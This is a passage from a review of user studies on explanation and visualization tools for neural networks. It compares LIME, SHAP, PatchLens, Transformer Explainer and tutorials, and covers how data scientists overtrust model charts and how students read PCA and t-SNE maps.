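In the first round, the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.58), and neither group predicted the network's outputs well. SHAP users were right in 34% of cases, about the rate expected from picking one of the three classes at random, although some of their other answers were "I do not know". In the second round, both groups improved, and LIME users scored significantly higher overall (p = 0.029). The overall score also included questions about the effects of individual features, and on predictions alone the groups did not differ significantly.

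Participants improved greatly from one round to the next, but the cause is uncertain. They had already thought about the same two homes, so some would probably have improved without new explanations. They also saw more examples, each with its true class and the network's output. One LIME user said the explanations were unintuitive and that comparing the new home's features with those of the labelled examples was more useful. No third group saw the extra examples without LIME or SHAP charts, so the experiment can compare LIME with SHAP but cannot show whether either was better than no explanation.

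People were again poor judges of their own understanding. In an earlier task about how features influenced the network, Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of two homes had been harder. Fifteen said the first, and one explained that the second had been clear, but none of the 15 had answered the questions about the second home correctly. Among LIME users, confidence was unrelated to scores, and those with average confidence had a higher median score than those with high confidence. Among SHAP users, more confident people tended to score higher.

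### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

A language model has too many possible outputs for a test like the one on house prices, so researchers have mostly tested people on how such models work. Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens, which lets users read and swap a model's internal states, with Transformer Explainer, which animates the arithmetic of a prediction. They recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but were interested in how language tools work. After exclusions, 32 participants had worked through a guided PatchLens tutorial and 29 had used Transformer Explainer. Both groups then answered 13 multiple-choice questions on topics such as why models have a limited context and why a confident output can be wrong.

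| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean test score (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Mean self-rated understanding (of 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who mentioned trouble operating the tool | 35% | 10% |
| People who mentioned jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |

Transformer Explainer users scored an average of 1.22 questions higher than PatchLens users, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 questions in Transformer Explainer's favor to 0.34 in PatchLens's. With 61 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.20 questions. It would have needed about 200 people to detect a true difference of 1.22 as reliably.

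The interval runs from a lead of about a third of a question for PatchLens to a lead of at least two questions for Transformer Explainer. The result therefore does not establish that Transformer Explainer teaches more, or that the two tools teach equally well. It does make it unlikely that PatchLens users would score much higher on this test, so it gives no reason to prefer PatchLens when preparing students for such a test.

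Lincroft and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways, and the Transformer Explainer group scored higher each time. Dropping a question that depended on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach, reduced the difference to 0.91 questions out of 12. Restoring the six people they had excluded, four of them from the PatchLens group, reduced it to 0.54 out of 13. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start, which might explain part of its lead, but adjusting for this and for exposure to AI in the media left the difference about the same.

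The experiment didn't test participants beforehand or include a group without a tool, so it can't show how much either group learned. PatchLens users got 57% of the questions right and Transformer Explainer users got 67%, where guessing would give 25%. But most participants used generative AI several times a week, and some may have already known many of the answers.

PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, even though they scored lower. Within each group, however, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Self-ratings may therefore help to tell stronger learners from weaker ones who used the same tool, but be a poor way to choose between tools.

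### More prompts and less effort

The groups differed most clearly in the prompts they wrote. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, compared with one in the Transformer Explainer group. Many adapted examples from the tutorial, which uses a sentence about having mentioned a favourite colour earlier to show that the model's only input is the prompt. One participant changed the colour to a kind of pet, then asked for their mother's name, which they had supposedly told the model the day before. Transformer Explainer also accepts any text, but 26 of the 27 prompts its users ran only added words to the default sentence.

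Much of this comes from the tools' designs. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial repeatedly suggests that users try their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. The result shows that a tool can get beginners to experiment, which might help them learn, but the group that experimented more did not score higher.

PatchLens users also reported less mental demand (p = 0.009). In a random pair with one user from each group, the PatchLens user would be 38 percentage points more likely to report the lower demand than the higher one. This may be because PatchLens teaches fewer terms, rather than because it explains the same material more simply. Its tutorial covers little of the field's vocabulary beyond "token" and "next-token prediction", while Transformer Explainer introduces embeddings, attention heads and sampling settings.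 PatchLens users complained more about the controls, and both tools fell below the usual benchmark for acceptable usability.

### Interactive tools against reading and watching

Both groups in the PatchLens experiment used an interactive tool, so the experiment can't show whether interaction is better than reading. Cho and colleagues tested this with three groups. One used Transformer Explainer, one read a popular blog post and one watched a popular series of videos, each for up to 45 minutes. Instructors helped cut the blog post and videos to the relevant parts and reviewed the seven quiz questions, which covered only concepts found in all three sources.

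The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly (about five of seven), significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for each). The tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would have given p-values of about 0.04, so the evidence is moderate. Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, for engaging too little or rushing the quiz. The results therefore apply to motivated learners, and the comparison could be biased if the exclusions removed different kinds of people from each group.

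Transformer Explainer's advantage was clearest over the video on the model's overall structure, and over the blog on how the model turns scores into a choice of word. The tool lets users explore the structure and adjust the settings for that choice. Its users did less well on the feedforward network, the only tested topic without its own interactive elements. This suggests that interaction helped, but the tool's diagrams may also have contributed, as may its 20-step guide, which users rated as its most helpful feature. Comparing the tool with a version that has the same guide and diagrams but no controls would better test the effect of interaction.

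TransforLearn, an earlier interactive tutorial on transformers, also did better than blog posts in a smaller experiment. Eight computer science students used the tutorial and eight read blog posts; all were beginners with transformers. Lincroft and colleagues note that TransforLearn users answered most conceptual questions more accurately and several significantly faster. However, the students could consult their source while answering, and the blog posts did not properly explain some of the tested points, such as the structure of the feedforward network. TransforLearn's lead on those questions shows that it covered more of the tested material, which a longer blog post could also have done.

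*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit from interaction in a larger experiment. The 605 participants were each assigned to one of four topics and to an interactive tutorial, a PDF with the same text, or no tutorial. The topics were language models, fairness, diversity, and the assumptions built into datasets. Participants answered two questions about a realistic AI failure before the tutorial and further questions on the same topic afterwards.

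On the topic of datasets, the average score rose 14 points with the interactive tutorial, from 53% to 67%, and 12 points without a tutorial, from 46% to 58%. Across all topics, after adjustment for earlier scores, the PDF group finished 1 percentage point below the interactive group, and the group without a tutorial finished 4 points below it. Neither difference was significant. On questions about topics they hadn't studied, people with the interactive tutorial did better than those without one, but not significantly better than those who had read the PDF.

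Scores on language models fell in all three groups. The interactive tutorial let people hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model suggested for the gap. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than topics such as fairness and that learners need more guidance. Lincroft and colleagues propose instead that the tutorial may have shown the wrong thing, because it displayed the model's suggestions but not its internal states. Neither account explains why people who had no tutorial also did worse. The later questions may have been harder, in which case the drop is weak evidence about the tutorials.

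Participants' confidence nevertheless went up. After the tutorial, self-rated general AI literacy rose significantly in both groups, from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 in the interactive group on this topic and by 0.15 in the PDF group. Someone looking only at these ratings would have concluded that both tutorials succeeded.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts too much

Professionals also misjudge what they have understood. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can read the model itself.

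Kaur and colleagues built common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the true age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the dataset's average. Analysts often fill in missing ages this way, and here it made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly 38. They then asked questions that should have led participants to the problems, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

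| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
| --- | --- |
| The data are from 1994 and may be out of date | 10 |
| A few misclassified cases are not enough to improve a model | 8 |
| Many ages were filled in with the average | 4 |
| Two features contain the same information | 3 |
| Working hours are divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under several names | 1 |

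On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the jump at 38, said "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it," and then decided that it made sense. The chart showed the model accurately, but the user still drew the wrong conclusion. A readable model removes the risk of an unfaithful explanation, but someone still has to judge whether the pattern is reasonable.

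Some participants trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available. But two of the 11 largely stopped relying on their tool because it explained less than they had expected. In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues again found overtrust, and few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed.

The observations show that experienced people often miss a problem even when they have a chart in which it is visible. They don't show that SHAP or the GAM made anyone worse at finding problems, because no group worked with the data alone, and such a group might have noticed even fewer.

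Jalali and colleagues later observed one of the same mistakes with SHAP, although they did not set out to repeat the study. The axis of a SHAP chart can change from one prediction to the next, so a long bar may represent a tiny contribution. One of Kaur's participants called incompatible scales a "cardinal sin of visualization", but many others compared the bars without noticing that the scales differed. Participants in the house-price experiment were misled in the same way. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales, which are easy to adopt, but they didn't test whether these prevent the mistake.

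Teaching people about a model's limits is another possible remedy, but the evidence that Lincroft and colleagues cite on it is mixed. In a 2025 experiment, Puppart and Aru gave people a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The lesson didn't make them less likely to adopt incorrect recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. In 2026, Clerc and colleagues found that students judged a chatbot's responses more accurately after a two-hour workshop. These experiments measured reliance more directly than the studies of displays did, but neither tested a visual analytics system.

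### Knowing the method behind a map

Some mistakes may come from not knowing how a method works. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this for PCA and t-SNE, which many systems use to map a network's activations. They gave 47 university students 35 multiple-choice questions and kept the responses of 44. Five questions tested whether the students could read an ordinary scatterplot. For each method, five more tested whether they knew how it works, and ten required them to draw conclusions from a map of wine samples.

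Students answered 97% of the questions about reading a scatterplot correctly, but only 58% of those about PCA maps and 57% of those about t-SNE maps. In one t-SNE question, students saw two wines marked on the map and had to say whether the distance between them was above or below average. Students who read the scatterplot perfectly would still choose the wrong answer if they didn't know that large distances on a t-SNE map can't be read as distances in the original data.

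Students who knew more about a method drew more correct conclusions from its maps. The correlation was 0.65 for PCA (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.80) and 0.45 for t-SNE (0.18 to 0.66). Knowledge scores accounted for about 43% of the variation in map scores for PCA and 20% for t-SNE. Students who knew more were no faster, and with PCA they took longer on average, perhaps because they were working out the answer while others guessed.

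Xia and colleagues did not teach anyone about PCA, so these correlations don't show that learning about it makes people better at reading its maps. More able or more careful students would do better on both parts. The two parts also overlap, since some map questions, like the one about the two wines, partly test knowledge of the method. The knowledge questions came first and may have reminded students of facts they then used. Some students were told the topics in advance, but adjusting for this hardly changed the correlations. Researchers could test whether knowledge helps by teaching the method to a random half of the participants and giving everyone the same maps.

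When users misread a map of activations, designers may blame the colours or the layout, even if the problem is that users don't know what t-SNE does to distances. Asking users a few questions about t-SNE before or after the test session would help tell these problems apart.

### Which abilities have improved

The table lists the gains these experiments found and what each gain was relative to.

| Ability | Gain | Compared with |
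| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading rules | About 7 to 19 seconds faster per question, with almost the same accuracy | The same rules as ordinary text |
| Identifying a rule's features and important conditions | Fewer errors but more time with FIPER, without a statistical test | Raw text and a block display, both without attributions |
| Answering questions about how transformers work | Higher scores with Transformer Explainer and TransforLearn | Blog posts and, for Transformer Explainer, also videos |
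| Predicting a network's output and recognising its errors | More correct answers after extra explained examples | The same people's earlier answers about the same cases |
| Relying on a network only when it is right | Not tested with any of these displays | |

The gains in reading speed and in knowledge of transformers have the best support, because separate comparison groups used a reasonable alternative. But a doctor or developer usually needs to know whether the rules describe the network or why a particular model gave a wrong answer, and people can read rules quickly or understand how transformers work without knowing either. Only the house-price study addresses these questions, and it had no group without explanations.
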